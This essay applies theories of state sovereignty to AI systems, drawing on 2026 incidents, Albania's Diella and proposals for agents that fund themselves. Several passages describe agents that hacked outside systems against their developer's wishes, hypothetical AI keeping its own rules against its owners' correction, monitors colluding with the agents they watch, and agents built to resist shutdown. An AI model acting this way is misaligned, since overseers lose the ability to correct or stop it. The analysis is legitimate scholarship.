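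Agents can also stop a flow without choosing what to block, and so without controlling it. In early July, their heavy activity took down an OpenAI service that supplies software packages, which blocked everyone who depended on it, including the agents themselves.

### When a crossing breaches a state's sovereignty

In international law, the obligation to respect sovereignty binds states, so an AI agent that breaks into a government website does not itself breach it. Some governments dispute that this obligation exists, but van Benthem assumes it does and considers how AI affects it. She follows the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, under which a state breaches the obligation if it infringes another state's territorial integrity, or if it interferes with or takes over functions that inherently belong to government.

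Van Benthem connects AI to the obligation in two ways. First, a state may want to protect its AI. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and such a designation may affect how the obligation applies when another state interferes with them. Second, AI may cause harm abroad that nobody intended. The 2026 incidents involved companies, or companies and governments, but she expects that similar ones could soon arise between states. For example, a state might use an AI model to defend itself against outside threats, and the model, without its deployers' knowledge, might mount an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. The legal question is whether a breach requires intent.

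Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argued that the AI does not control what crosses borders. A cyber operation is a wrongful act under international law only if it is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation that the state owes. A state is responsible for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Criminals and patriotic hackers who act alone generally do not put any state in breach.

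Suppose a state, meaning no harm, sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network, and the program unexpectedly damages the network. On Schmitt's view, the state has breached the other's sovereignty if the damage is serious enough. If good intentions were an excuse, the victim would have no right to reparations for another state's mistake. Schmitt adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for that state to carry the risk. The separate rule against intervention, which forbids coercing a state in matters it may decide freely, does require intent. By this reasoning, van Benthem's runaway defensive system could put its state in breach of the obligation to respect sovereignty, but not of the rule against intervention.

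States disagree about how serious the effects must be, and some dispute the rule itself. Physical damage clearly qualifies, and the prevailing view in 2020 was that a permanent loss of function does too. Interference with a governmental function, such as collecting taxes or running an election, qualifies even without damage. France has taken the much broader position that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. The British government said in 2018 that no such rule existed for cyber activity. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains such disagreements by a trade-off. A state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but has less freedom for its own operations abroad than one that rejects or limits it.

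In the Australian case, a private company was running the agent for training or evaluation. Unless the company was acting for a government, no state breached Australia's sovereignty. A breach would be doubtful even if an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, because the agent read unpublished data, no one has reported damage to the site, and international lawyers generally do not treat spying alone as a wrongful act. It might still be a breach under the French approach.

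A legal breach is therefore poor evidence that an AI system controls what crosses a border. A program that wiped a foreign ministry's servers could put the state that sent it in breach, but it would not decide what crossed the border afterwards. A filter on a state's own network might control every incoming message without breaching anyone's sovereignty, because it operates only within that state. In neither case would the AI have legal sovereignty. Schmitt holds that autonomous systems are not independent actors in the legal system, since humans program them and decide to use them. When Australian lawmakers wanted answers about the June breach, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before them on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

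### Software that guards a border for someone else

Software that controls what crosses a border usually does so for its owner. Schmitt distinguishes passive cyber defences, which work inside the system they protect, from active ones, which reach beyond it. Most firewalls are passive, while a counter-attack on an intruder's machines is active. A passive defence can control a border without crossing one, so the most complete control may come from systems that get no news coverage.

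Such a system can be highly autonomous and still be under human control. On the account of autonomy that Schmitt adopts, nobody operates the system in real time, but people control it through its design and programming, and perhaps by watching it and stepping in.

OpenAI's response to the 2026 incidents is an example of software controlling the border of a company's network and alerting staff when it detects something suspicious. The company blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave its agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review, as Smalley and Greig report. It is putting more computing power into automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning to intervene sooner. OpenAI chose the rules and can change them, so under the attribution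 rule the control is delegated and belongs in OpenAI's profile.

This arrangement depends on the monitor having different aims from the agents it watches. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that a system people are trying to contain should not be responsible for its own containment. The same problem could arise with two separate systems. If an AI monitor came to share the goals of the agents it watched, they would count as one entity by the standard of shared goals, and the monitor would no longer guard OpenAI's border. In July the monitoring did raise the alarm, though late.

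### An invented example: a million payments a day

Banks use software to screen cross-border payments for links to crime and to people under sanctions. In an invented example, a bank's AI system checks 1,000,000 cross-border payments a day and stops 2% of them, or 20,000. Staff review 5% of the stopped payments, or 1,000, and reverse 10% of those decisions, so 100 payments go through. Staff therefore review 0.1% of the system's decisions and reverse 0.01%.

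Nobody reviews the other 19,000 stopped payments, so when the system stops a business's payment to a supplier, its decision is usually final. If the reviewed cases are a random sample, about 1,900 of the 19,000 are also mistakes that nobody corrects. Nobody reviews the 980,000 payments that the system let through either, so the reviews can't show how many of those it should have stopped.

The bank decides how suspicious a payment must look before the system stops it, and the state decides whom the bank may not pay, so the AI has less control over the flow than these numbers suggest. If the bank relaxed its threshold so that the system stopped 1% of payments instead of 2%, another 10,000 would go through each day, as many as the reviewers release in a hundred days. People exercise most of their control by setting the rules, and a count of the decisions they see leaves this out. The bank can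 also withdraw the system, and the state can order the bank to do so. The AI's control is therefore delegated, and it belongs in the profiles of the bank and the state.

A critic could answer that the bank's power to withdraw the system is only theoretical. If one employee can review 50 payments a day, the bank needs 20 people for its present reviews but would need 20,000 to check every payment by hand. It would more likely return to a simpler filter, buy another system or suspend payments for a while. If it could do none of these, it would have lost some of its freedom, but this alone would not give the AI control, just as a river does not control a factory that depends on it. Dependence would matter if the system could exploit it, for example by refusing to work under any rule but its own. A tester should ask whether the bank has ever switched the system off, for how long, and what happened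 to the payments.

The control would become the AI's own if the system set its own rule and kept to it against the wishes of the bank and the state. For example, it might start blocking payments to rivals of the company that supplies its computing power, and continue after the bank ordered it to stop because neither the bank nor the state could correct or remove it. Other changes might look just as dramatic but would not make the control the AI's own.

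| Change to the example | Whose control |
|---|---|
| Staff stop reviewing, so people see none of the decisions | Still delegated |
| The number of payments rises tenfold | Still delegated |
| The system's criteria drift as it learns, but the bank can restore the old ones | Still delegated, though the system altered some of the terms |
| The bank can no longer switch the system off, but the system keeps to the bank's rule | Not the AI's own, because it is still following the bank's instructions |
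| Criminals take over the system and choose which payments pass | Seized, by the criminals |
| The system changes the rule, and neither the bank nor the state can restore it or remove the system | The AI's own |

The last change could be temporary. If engineers regained control after an hour, the system would still have controlled the flow of payments for that hour, and the record should state the duration. An hour of the system following its own rule would be stronger evidence of control than the days of administrator access at Hugging Face, because the system would have refused payments and its owners would have tried and failed to overrule it.

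### Whether control without a right is sovereignty

Even then, Philpott would say that the system had no sovereignty, since he regards control of a border as mere power. In the 1970s and 1980s, some scholars came to believe that states were losing control over flows of money, goods, people and information, and began to write that sovereignty was in crisis. Philpott thinks they arguably confused sovereignty with power.

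Krasner's reply is that he records how people use the word. He and Philpott agree that interdependence sovereignty consists of control, and disagree only about whether it should be called sovereignty. Philpott concedes that unanimity is too high a standard when so many definitions are in circulation, and he calls Krasner's catalogue as thorough and useful as any scholar has offered.

Krasner's reply works less well for an AI system than for a state. He recorded how people talked about states, whose right to manage their borders was not in dispute. An AI that controlled payments would have the ability to manage them without the right to do so. Calling this interdependence sovereignty stretches that usage, so a tester who does so should state that the finding is about control alone.

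The AI's lack of a recognized right would also matter in practice. A state that loses control of its border can still demand that others respect the border. Australia's government could call the June breach unacceptable because nobody doubted its right to decide who saw its unpublished data. If engineers took control of the payments back from the AI, it would have no such grounds for complaint, because nobody had acknowledged that it had a right to control them.

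## Does the AI govern anyone?

Domestic sovereignty requires acceptance as well as control. A filter, for example, can control a border without anyone agreeing that it should, but to have domestic sovereignty, an AI system would need subjects who treat its decisions as binding and act differently because of them.

An AI could have a formal office or effective control without having both. Albania's government has given an AI system the title of minister, but the title carries no power to decide anything. Officials may also follow software that has no title, because they cannot check its output.

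### Who the governed would be

No AI system rules the people of a territory. In a functional domain, an AI system could govern the people or companies whose affairs it handles, such as bidders for government contracts, or it could govern other AI agents.

A company bidding to build a road depends on whoever scores the bids, but only in a narrow domain, since others decide its taxes and planning permits. The company may still find that domain hard to leave, because only one government buys roads in that country. A driver who dislikes a navigation program's route can ignore it and lose a few minutes. Scoring bids is therefore closer to governing than giving directions is, even if the navigation program has far more users.

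AI agents are a harder case. If the subordinates of the manufacturer's purchasing agent share its goals, they are all part of one entity by the standard of Arbel and colleagues, and the purchasing agent governs them only as a person governs her own hands. A coordinating agent might instead allocate warehouse delivery slots among agents that belong to rival suppliers. Each supplier's agent would prefer a better slot and could refuse the one it gets, so the coordinator would have something like a population to govern.

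Acceptance would still be doubtful, because if a supplier has instructed its agent to obey the coordinator, the agent's obedience shows the supplier's acceptance rather than its own. Directing agents should count as governing only if they have separate goals, could refuse, and comply without their operators having told them to. On the known facts, the agents that turned a German website into a bulletin board do not meet this standard, because agents can exchange messages without any of them having final authority. A tester should also record agents and people separately, since governing agents does not show that a system could govern people.

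### Being believed and being obeyed

People often follow an AI system's recommendations because they think the recommendations are right, which is different from accepting its authority. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast does not think the forecaster has a right to decide what she carries, and if she comes to doubt the forecast, she leaves the umbrella at home. A defendant who thinks a judge is wrong may appeal, but he pays the damages if the appeal fails. The best evidence of acceptance therefore comes from cases in which people think the AI has made a mistake. If they ignore its decision, they were only relying on its accuracy. If they comply and ask it to reconsider, they may be treating it as entitled to decide.

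Even when people obey in this way, they may be accepting someone else's authority. Drivers stop at a red light although they can see that nothing is coming. The light regulates their behaviour, but they accept the authority of the state that installed it, and if a police officer waves them through, they go. The attribution rule thus applies to authority as well as to control. An AI system has authority of its own only if people would still accept its decisions without the institution behind it.

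The ability to regulate behaviour is easier to observe. If the system changes a rule, the tester can check whether conduct changes, especially among those who preferred the old rule. A payment system that withholds money until a supplier files a safety certificate regulates suppliers, whether or not they accept its right to do so.

### Diella, a minister by title

Albania's Diella began as a virtual assistant in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. The newspaper Dawn reported a plan to give Diella all decisions on public tenders, which Rama said would then be completely free of corruption. Earlier political avatars had proposed policies or monitored what voters wanted. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* treats Diella as different because its assigned task was public procurement. A system that actually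 decided who received public contracts would regulate the conduct of every company that wanted one.

The president's decrees gave Diella much less than Rama had announced. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) explains that the decrees of 12 and 15 September 2025, which appointed the prime minister and the cabinet, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They gave the software no powers. Rama told parliament that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. He then gave the avatar the floor. The German broadcaster DW reported that its speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", but this claim is not evidence that Diella has authority.

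Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* records two further complaints that the party made in public. Its parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, dismissed Diella as a propaganda invention, and the party warned against delegating public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a system that exists only for propaganda makes no choices that anyone has to answer for.

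The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its statement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), sets out a general principle derived from the rule of law. Under this principle, the use of AI cannot alter the constitutional and legal order under which officials exercise public powers and answer for them, and a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

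It then considered three grounds on which it might have jurisdiction, and none of them applied:

- The Court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to any such dispute and had no standing to raise one.
- It can check the eligibility and appointment of constitutional officials, but whatever the decrees called Diella, there was no such official to check.

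The Court's full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the Court describes the virtual minister as a program without a body, legal capacity or the capacity to act independently. It therefore has no rights of its own. Diella is not a ministry either, because it lacks an organisational structure, independent assets and legal responsibility for its acts. The Court classed it as a platform for processing data in public procurement. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

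The majority found nothing that it had jurisdiction to review, so the decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes. It did not hold that the constitution allows an AI minister. In effect, Diella kept its title because the title confers no power. If the decrees had authorised it to award contracts, the Court could hardly have said that they created no new powers, and the case for reviewing them would have been stronger.

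Under the Court's ruling, Diella has no legal authority, but the ruling can't settle whether it has authority in practice. A procurement officer might still award every contract to whichever bid the software ranked first, and the Court's description of Diella as a data-processing instrument would remain accurate.

There is little public evidence of what Diella has decided. AlgorithmWatch thought it likely that the system would at least partly determine which bids won, but the government had not published details of how it would work. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. The notice does not mention Diella, but it suggests that AI was not yet a regular part of procurement at the time.

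Diella's most recent public task was to present a reform that centralises state purchasing, which it did in a video message in November 2026. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (24 Orë, 2026) covered the message. The public broadcaster RTSH carried the same story under the same title (Kalemi, 2026), alongside headlines about a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, and Rama's promise that public procurement would have its own administration. No tender that Diella decided has come to light. Without access to the procurement files, a tester should record its control in fact as "unknown" and note that the signs point towards none.

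If Diella does turn out to rank bids, the next step is to find out who set the ranking criteria. The National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, is under investigation. Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of steering tenders towards friendly companies. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still under way a year after Diella's appointment. Startmag mentions no allegation that anyone tampered with Diella. But if someone at such an agency adjusted the criteria to favour a friend, the decision would look like an AI's to the losing companies, while the control would belong in that person's profile rather than Diella's.

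### Officials who follow what they cannot check

The deputies could challenge Diella because a decree named it. They would have had much less to challenge if procurement officers had quietly started using an unnamed program's rankings. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that government agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while the legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still designed for human officials. The official who formally makes a decision may in practice only sign it.

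An official can end up in this position without being lazy. The system may draw on more records than she could read in a week, and even the people who built it may not understand its scoring. She also risks more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for following it when it is wrong, since she can then point to the system.

It is hard to judge such reliance only from how often officials override the AI's advice. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims, the system gives the wrong recommendation in 50 of them, and officials override it in 20, or 2% of cases. If they examine the claims carefully, all 20 overrides might correct real errors, which would be 40% of the system's mistakes. If they override at random to appear diligent, they would on average correct one mistake and spoil 19 correct decisions. A low override rate may also mean only that the system makes few mistakes. To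 tell these cases apart, the office could mix in some recommendations it already knew to be wrong and count how many the officials caught.

If the officials caught none of the system's mistakes, the system would decide every claim in practice, but the attribution rule would still require the tester to find out who sets its terms. If the ministry ordered a stricter threshold on Monday and twenty local offices refused more claims on Tuesday, without any caseworker changing her mind, the ministry would have taken control from the caseworkers. Human caseworkers can interpret a harsh rule generously or apply it slowly, and software lets the ministry bypass them. Officials' reliance on AI can therefore strengthen a government's domestic sovereignty.

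If the company that supplies the system set the threshold without telling the ministry, control would have passed to the company. The system might also follow a rule that no one chose. For example, it might have learned from old files to refuse claims from a particular district, without anyone noticing. As with the bank's drifting criteria, control would still be delegated as long as the ministry could correct the system once it found out.

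### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover by AI. These systems serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people to function. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has a reason to keep them fairly content. As AI takes over this work, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases may also count for less. Losses in one area make losses in another more likely, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Existing incentives are enough to drive the process, even without a single transformative advance or an AI with hostile goals. In the worst case the loss is permanent, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

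Gradual disempowerment would not require any law to change. Parliaments could still vote and ministers could still sign, so people would keep authority while losing control. In Krasner's terms, Zaire in the 1990s had lost both halves of domestic sovereignty, but a gradually disempowered state would have lost only control, and its institutions might still look healthy.

But the argument shows that people could lose control, not that an AI would gain it. Suppose that every finance ministry automates its decisions because foreign rivals have done so. Each ministry still has the legal right to switch its system off, but doing so would put it at too great a disadvantage against its rivals. AI systems would carry out the decisions, while competition between states would largely determine their terms. Under the attribution rule, this is not control of the AI's own. The control half of domestic sovereignty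 might have no holder. The conclusion that AI systems govern needs a further premise, for example that the systems share goals of their own and act together to stay in charge.

The remedy depends on whether an AI governs or nobody does, though the difference may not matter to a citizen whose claim has just been refused. If competition keeps the ministries from switching their systems off, states could restore the ministries' control by agreeing to slow down together, and the paper calls for international coordination and comprehensive regulation. If the AI systems themselves were holding on to control, governments would have to overpower or bargain with them.

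*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's. It finds that these scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption about AI has held up well so far. The assumption about people is less certain, since they might respond once they noticed the loss. The Albanian deputies went to court over a minister that may never have decided a tender, but they were reacting to a highly visible appointment. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would give opponents fewer such occasions, because each step could look like an ordinary software purchase.

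### What would count as a positive finding

The clearest sign that an AI governed people would be that they kept obeying its orders after the responsible human had withdrawn them. For example, a procurement system might award a road contract, and the minister might then publicly cancel the award and tell officials to ignore the system. If the officials still signed the contract and the losing bidders accepted the result, the minister's backing could no longer explain their obedience.

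Other explanations would remain, and the tester would have to rule them out:

| Why the award still goes ahead | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The officials have not heard about the cancellation | Nothing about the AI |
| The payment software releases the money automatically and nobody can stop it | Control for as long as it lasts, but no accepted authority |
| A rival minister wants the award to stand and the officials follow him | The rival's authority |
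| The officials think that the system's ranking is more accurate than the minister's judgement | Trust in its accuracy, and perhaps the beginning of authority |
| The officials think that the system, and not the minister, has the right to decide | Authority in fact |

The fourth explanation is the most likely to cause disagreement. Officials who trust the system's accuracy could gradually come to think it should have the last word, and they might not be able to say when their view changed. The tester could look for a case where officials thought the system was wrong but still carried out its decision, against the minister's orders.

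Authority could also appear without any conflict with a minister. Suppose that two neighbouring farmers take their disputes over water to an AI system, though no contract binds them to its answer and no court would enforce it. If the loser regularly gives up the water, although he thinks the decision was wrong and could easily ignore it, the system has some of the authority of a village elder. The record should state that this authority covers only two people and one stream. The system might have no means of making anyone comply, but if its decisions reliably changed how the farmers used the water, both halves of domestic sovereignty, authority and control, would be present on a very small scale.

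Even then, the company that runs the system might have written its principles for dividing the water. The farmers would then be accepting the company's rules, perhaps without knowing it. The authority would be the AI's own only if the system had worked out or changed the principles itself and the farmers still followed its decisions after the company had disowned those decisions.

In the equivalent test for AI agents, the warehouse owner would switch off the coordinating agent's official role and tell the suppliers' agents that they were free to choose their own slots. If they kept to the coordinator's allocation, the tester would first have to check whether it was just the most convenient arrangement. Drivers would keep to one side of the road for that reason even without a government. Better evidence would be an agent giving up a slot because the coordinator had assigned it to another agent,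 even though it wanted the slot and could have taken it without penalty.

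## Can the AI keep outside authority out?

An entity has Westphalian sovereignty when it keeps outside authority out of its own decisions. For a state, the outsiders are other governments, foreign creditors and international bodies. For an AI system, they are the company that trained it, the organisation that runs it, the firm that supplies its computing power and the state where its servers are located. Current commercial systems keep none of them out. Some designers want to build agents that no single outsider could switch off. Such agents might come close to Westphalian sovereignty in practice, though they would still lack it in law.

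### Exclusion in fact and in law

The two halves of Krasner's 2001 definition, exclusion in fact and exclusion in law, need separate tests.

An AI system keeps outside authority out in fact if no outsider sets or changes how it decides, for example by rewriting its instructions, editing its memory, taking away its tools or retraining the model. It does so in law if a rule forbids outsiders to do these things. The lack of a rule permitting them is not enough. An uninhabited island that no state owns is not sovereign, since any state may try to claim it. Likewise, if an agent's owner dies without heirs, perhaps nobody has a right to instruct the agent, but nothing protects it from anyone who tries.

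Krasner describes Westphalian sovereignty as a matter of authority, but he also treats outside rule by force, such as the Soviet Union's in eastern Europe, as a breach of it. A hijacker who rewrites an AI agent's instructions therefore commits a breach, even though nobody acknowledges the hijacker's right to give orders. Pressure alone is not a breach, so a cloud company could double the prices it charges an agent without committing one. It would commit one if it required the agent to submit its plans for approval, because it would then have a part in the agent's decisions.

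The most useful evidence is a case in which an outsider tried to redirect the system and failed. A system that nobody has tried to redirect may be free of outside authority because outsiders have ignored it, as Somalia was in the late 1990s.

### Who has authority over an AI system

Four kinds of outsider have power over an ordinary AI system, and each has some basis for it in law.

| Outsider | Power in fact | Usual basis in law |
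|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, sets limits on its behaviour, retrains or withdraws it | Ownership of the model and contracts with customers |
| Operator | Gives the system its task, tools and credentials | Ownership of the accounts and data |
| Supplier of computing power | Stops the machines or suspends the account | Terms of service |
| Host state | Orders the others to act, or seizes the machines | Jurisdiction over its territory |

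These powers can pass from one outsider to another without the AI gaining anything. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses much of its power to operators, because anyone with a copy can then run and retrain the model.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the rules now rest on five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. But it still sets firm limits on that judgement and keeps the models under human oversight.

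A model with fewer detailed rules has more discretion, but discretion is not Westphalian sovereignty. A government may let its ambassador decide how to conduct a negotiation and still recall her the next day. OpenAI's revision is evidence of outside authority, since the company changed how its models are meant to act without needing any model's agreement. The document is weaker evidence of how models actually behave. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems against the company's wishes, and the company described the Australian case as "misaligned model activity". The agents disobeyed an authority that continued to exist.

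A model that refuses a user's request may be following its developer's rules rather than acting independently. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the limits that Anthropic placed on the military use of Claude. They were disputing which of them could set the model's terms, and the model was not a party to the dispute. On 26 March, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling the company a "supply chain risk". In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that private companies now help set the limits of military power. If Claude had refused a military task under Anthropic's limits, the refusal would have shown Anthropic's power over Claude and, to some extent, over the Pentagon.

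### Convention, contract, coercion and imposition

Krasner identifies four ways states lose autonomy: convention, contract, coercion and imposition. Rulers enter conventions and contracts voluntarily because they expect to gain. Coercion and imposition leave the target worse off. He also distinguishes the four by whether each side's conduct depends on what the other does, as it does in contracts and coercion but not in conventions and imposition.

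In a convention, a ruler accepts outside scrutiny whether or not others keep their promises. The European Convention on Human Rights created a court whose decisions bind national authorities, and the Convention's institutions led to changes in trial procedures in Sweden and detention practices in Belgium and Germany. A hypothetical AI equivalent is an agent with its own funds that opens its records to an auditor and accepts the auditor's rulings, whatever other agents do. If the agent only promised good conduct and had no auditor, it would keep its autonomy.

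*Treaty-Following AI* proposes an arrangement that binds states, although it resembles a convention for AI. States would build agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. A defence ministry's own agent could then refuse its orders. The ministry would lose some power over the agent because its government had agreed to the treaty, and the agent would just have one more set of outside rules to follow.

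In a contract, an actor gives up some autonomy in return for something else. When the Ottoman Empire was close to default in 1881, it let its creditors collect some of its taxes, and by 1912 the creditors' administration had more than 8,000 employees. An AI agent short of computing power might similarly let a supplier veto some of its plans in return for credit. The veto would compromise the agent's autonomy in a way that paying the supplier's bill would not.

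Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay on the July 2026 incident, proposes a bargain on a larger scale. Agents without a human owner would carry permanent identifiers, and those that obeyed the law could trade in the legitimate economy. The "algorithmic corporation" of Arbel and colleagues is a similar exchange in which AIs would gain access to property and courts but would have to answer for harm. Such an offer is a contract if the agents had been shut out of the market, because they gain by registering. It is closer to coercion if they had been trading freely and a government then excluded them until they registered, because the government removed the option they preferred.

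Coercion works by threats, which the target can still defy if it accepts the consequences. Krasner cites a study of 106 cases of economic sanctions in the twentieth century, sixteen of which aimed to remove a ruler or change a country's institutions. Ball would have authorities blacklist criminal agents and freeze their assets. A freeze that works as a fine only reduces an agent's budget. A freeze that lasts until the agent accepts a government overseer is a better parallel to sanctions meant to change a regime, because it changes how the agent makes decisions.

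Imposition leaves the target no choice. The United States sent troops into several Caribbean and Central American countries and imposed constitutions and foreign control of customs. For an AI system, the clearest case is retraining, because a developer can alter a model's weights whether or not the running system objects. The agents also could not refuse OpenAI's decision to stop the July test runs and quarantine the weights.

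The four modes, like the four kinds of sovereignty, apply only to an actor with aims. If an agent signs an auditor's terms only because its developer trained it to, the developer has made the agreement. If a system has no aims of its own, retraining it is maintenance, because it doesn't override anything the system was trying to do.

### Whether an AI ever had autonomy to lose

A sceptic could object that the comparison fails because outsiders made the AI. Czechoslovakia had a government that the Soviet Union could subdue, but a language model never had independence for its developer to take away.

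An entity passes this test if it excludes outside authority now, whether or not it once did. Krasner's own cases include states that outsiders constrained from the start. In 1832, Britain, France and Russia made Greece a monarchy and chose Otto, the under-age second son of the King of Bavaria, as its king. After the First World War, would-be rulers of new states had to accept treaties protecting minorities, or they would have had no states to rule. Krasner counts such conditions as violations of the sovereign state model because they limit the new state's autonomy. They do not violate international legal sovereignty, which a state has only after others recognise it.

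Krasner therefore treats origin as relevant, but his cases show that its effects can end. The new states repudiated the minority treaties once it became clear that neither the great powers nor the League of Nations would enforce them. The Greeks deposed Otto in 1862. Japan has governed itself since 1952 under a constitution that American occupation officials largely drafted, and few people would say those officials still have authority over the country.

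In Bosnia, by contrast, outsiders kept a role after they had written the rules. The Dayton Accords of 1995 created a human rights chamber whose decisions were binding. A committee of the Council of Europe appointed eight of its fourteen members, all eight of them foreigners. The chamber could pass to Bosnian control after five years if all the parties agreed. The foreign majority on the chamber is better evidence of outside authority than the drafters' nationality.

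A developer's influence on an AI goes deeper than a foreign constitution-writer's influence on a country, because training produces the AI's aims, whereas the Greeks had wishes of their own before Otto arrived and could come to resent him. Upbringing is a closer comparison. Parents shape what a child wants, but they no longer have authority over her when she is forty, because they can't decide what she does.

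A tester can check whether the agent follows the developer when the developer changes its mind. Suppose a developer trains an agent to buy only from European suppliers and later wants it to buy anywhere. If the agent changes its purchases as soon as the developer announces the new policy, the developer still has authority, even if it no longer has access to the agent's machines, much as a capital has authority over a colonial governor who obeys its letters. If the agent keeps buying only from European suppliers and nobody can make it stop, the developer's authority has ended, although its old decision still determines what the agent buys.

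In that last case, the agent might meet the factual half of Westphalian sovereignty without governing itself, because it might be unable to change the terms on which it acts.

### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Ball distinguishes rogue agents, which act without the approval of the people responsible for them, from sovereign agents, which run where no human can simply shut them down. He judges the July 2026 agents rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

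Ball adds that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, both of which would have been rational if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. The incident is therefore evidence that the agents disobeyed, but little evidence that they tried to become independent.

Ball's reference to a plug is slightly misleading as a test of Westphalian sovereignty. A small state can have Westphalian sovereignty even if a powerful neighbour could overrun it in a day, provided the neighbour exercises no authority over its government. But OpenAI did exercise authority over its agents. It trained them, set their task and ended their runs, so Ball's conclusion also follows from Krasner's definition.

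An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue. It might have no owner, pay for its own computing power, sell translations and obey the law. Ball expects such agents to appear and opposes banning all of them, because a ban would push those that could earn money legally towards crime. He would still restrict their purchases of land and their use of physical equipment, such as internet-connected bulldozers.

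He calls their arrival inevitable, partly because the same abilities make agents useful to businesses, and partly because some well-funded people have told him they intend to release such agents. These are good reasons to think somebody will try, but weaker evidence that the agents would last. That depends on whether they can cover their costs and whether governments and companies work together to stop them.

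### Infrastructural sovereignty

Hu and Rong say an agent has "infrastructural sovereignty" when the systems it runs on prevent any single party from overriding it. They call those systems' resistance to intervention "infrastructural hardness". An ordinary cloud service has little of it, because an identifiable company can stop the machines and a court can order the company to. A network has more if many independent operators run it and none can change it alone.

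On this account, an agent's intelligence does not determine how sovereign it is. A simple program that follows rigid rules could have a great deal of this kind of sovereignty on a network that nobody controls, while a brilliant agent on a company's cloud has none. This sovereignty also depends on the network, so every agent on it becomes weaker if the network fails, changes its rules or collapses financially.

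Hu and Rong give three examples. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue digital tokens to raise money and can create further agents. Hu and Rong rate it close to the maximum because even the developers cannot shut down an agent or obtain its keys once it is running. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its supporters launched a digital currency whose value briefly reached $1 billion. But its public presence depended on an X account that the company could suspend. In the Freysa experiment, an AI decided whether to release a pool of prize money. People could try to persuade it but could not overrule it, though its independence covered only that decision.

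Freysa also shows how Hu and Rong's concept differs from Krasner's. They ask who can end a system, whereas Westphalian sovereignty depends on who directs its decisions. Hu and Rong acknowledge that strangers may be able to manipulate an agent by tampering with its memory or the text it reads. An agent that nobody could switch off but any stranger could redirect would be very hard in their sense, but it would do little to exclude outsiders from its decisions. Honest persuasion is different, because an agent that accepts an argument has still made the decision itself.

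The word "single" in their definition also matters, because several parties acting together might stop an agent that no one party could. Krasner finds a similar pattern among states. Great powers have imposed their will on weak states when they agreed among themselves or accepted one another's spheres of influence, but when they disagreed, even a weak state could find a protector. An agent whose machines stood in several rival countries might likewise stay free only while those countries failed to cooperate. A treaty could end its freedom without any change in the technology.

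### Self-sovereign agents

Some proposals also require the agent to fund itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains its own resources and acts without ongoing human involvement. It must work without real-time supervision, earn and spend enough to keep running, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt when conditions change.

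They describe four levels, each of which removes a dependence on some outsider:

- At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power and can end the agent by withdrawing them.
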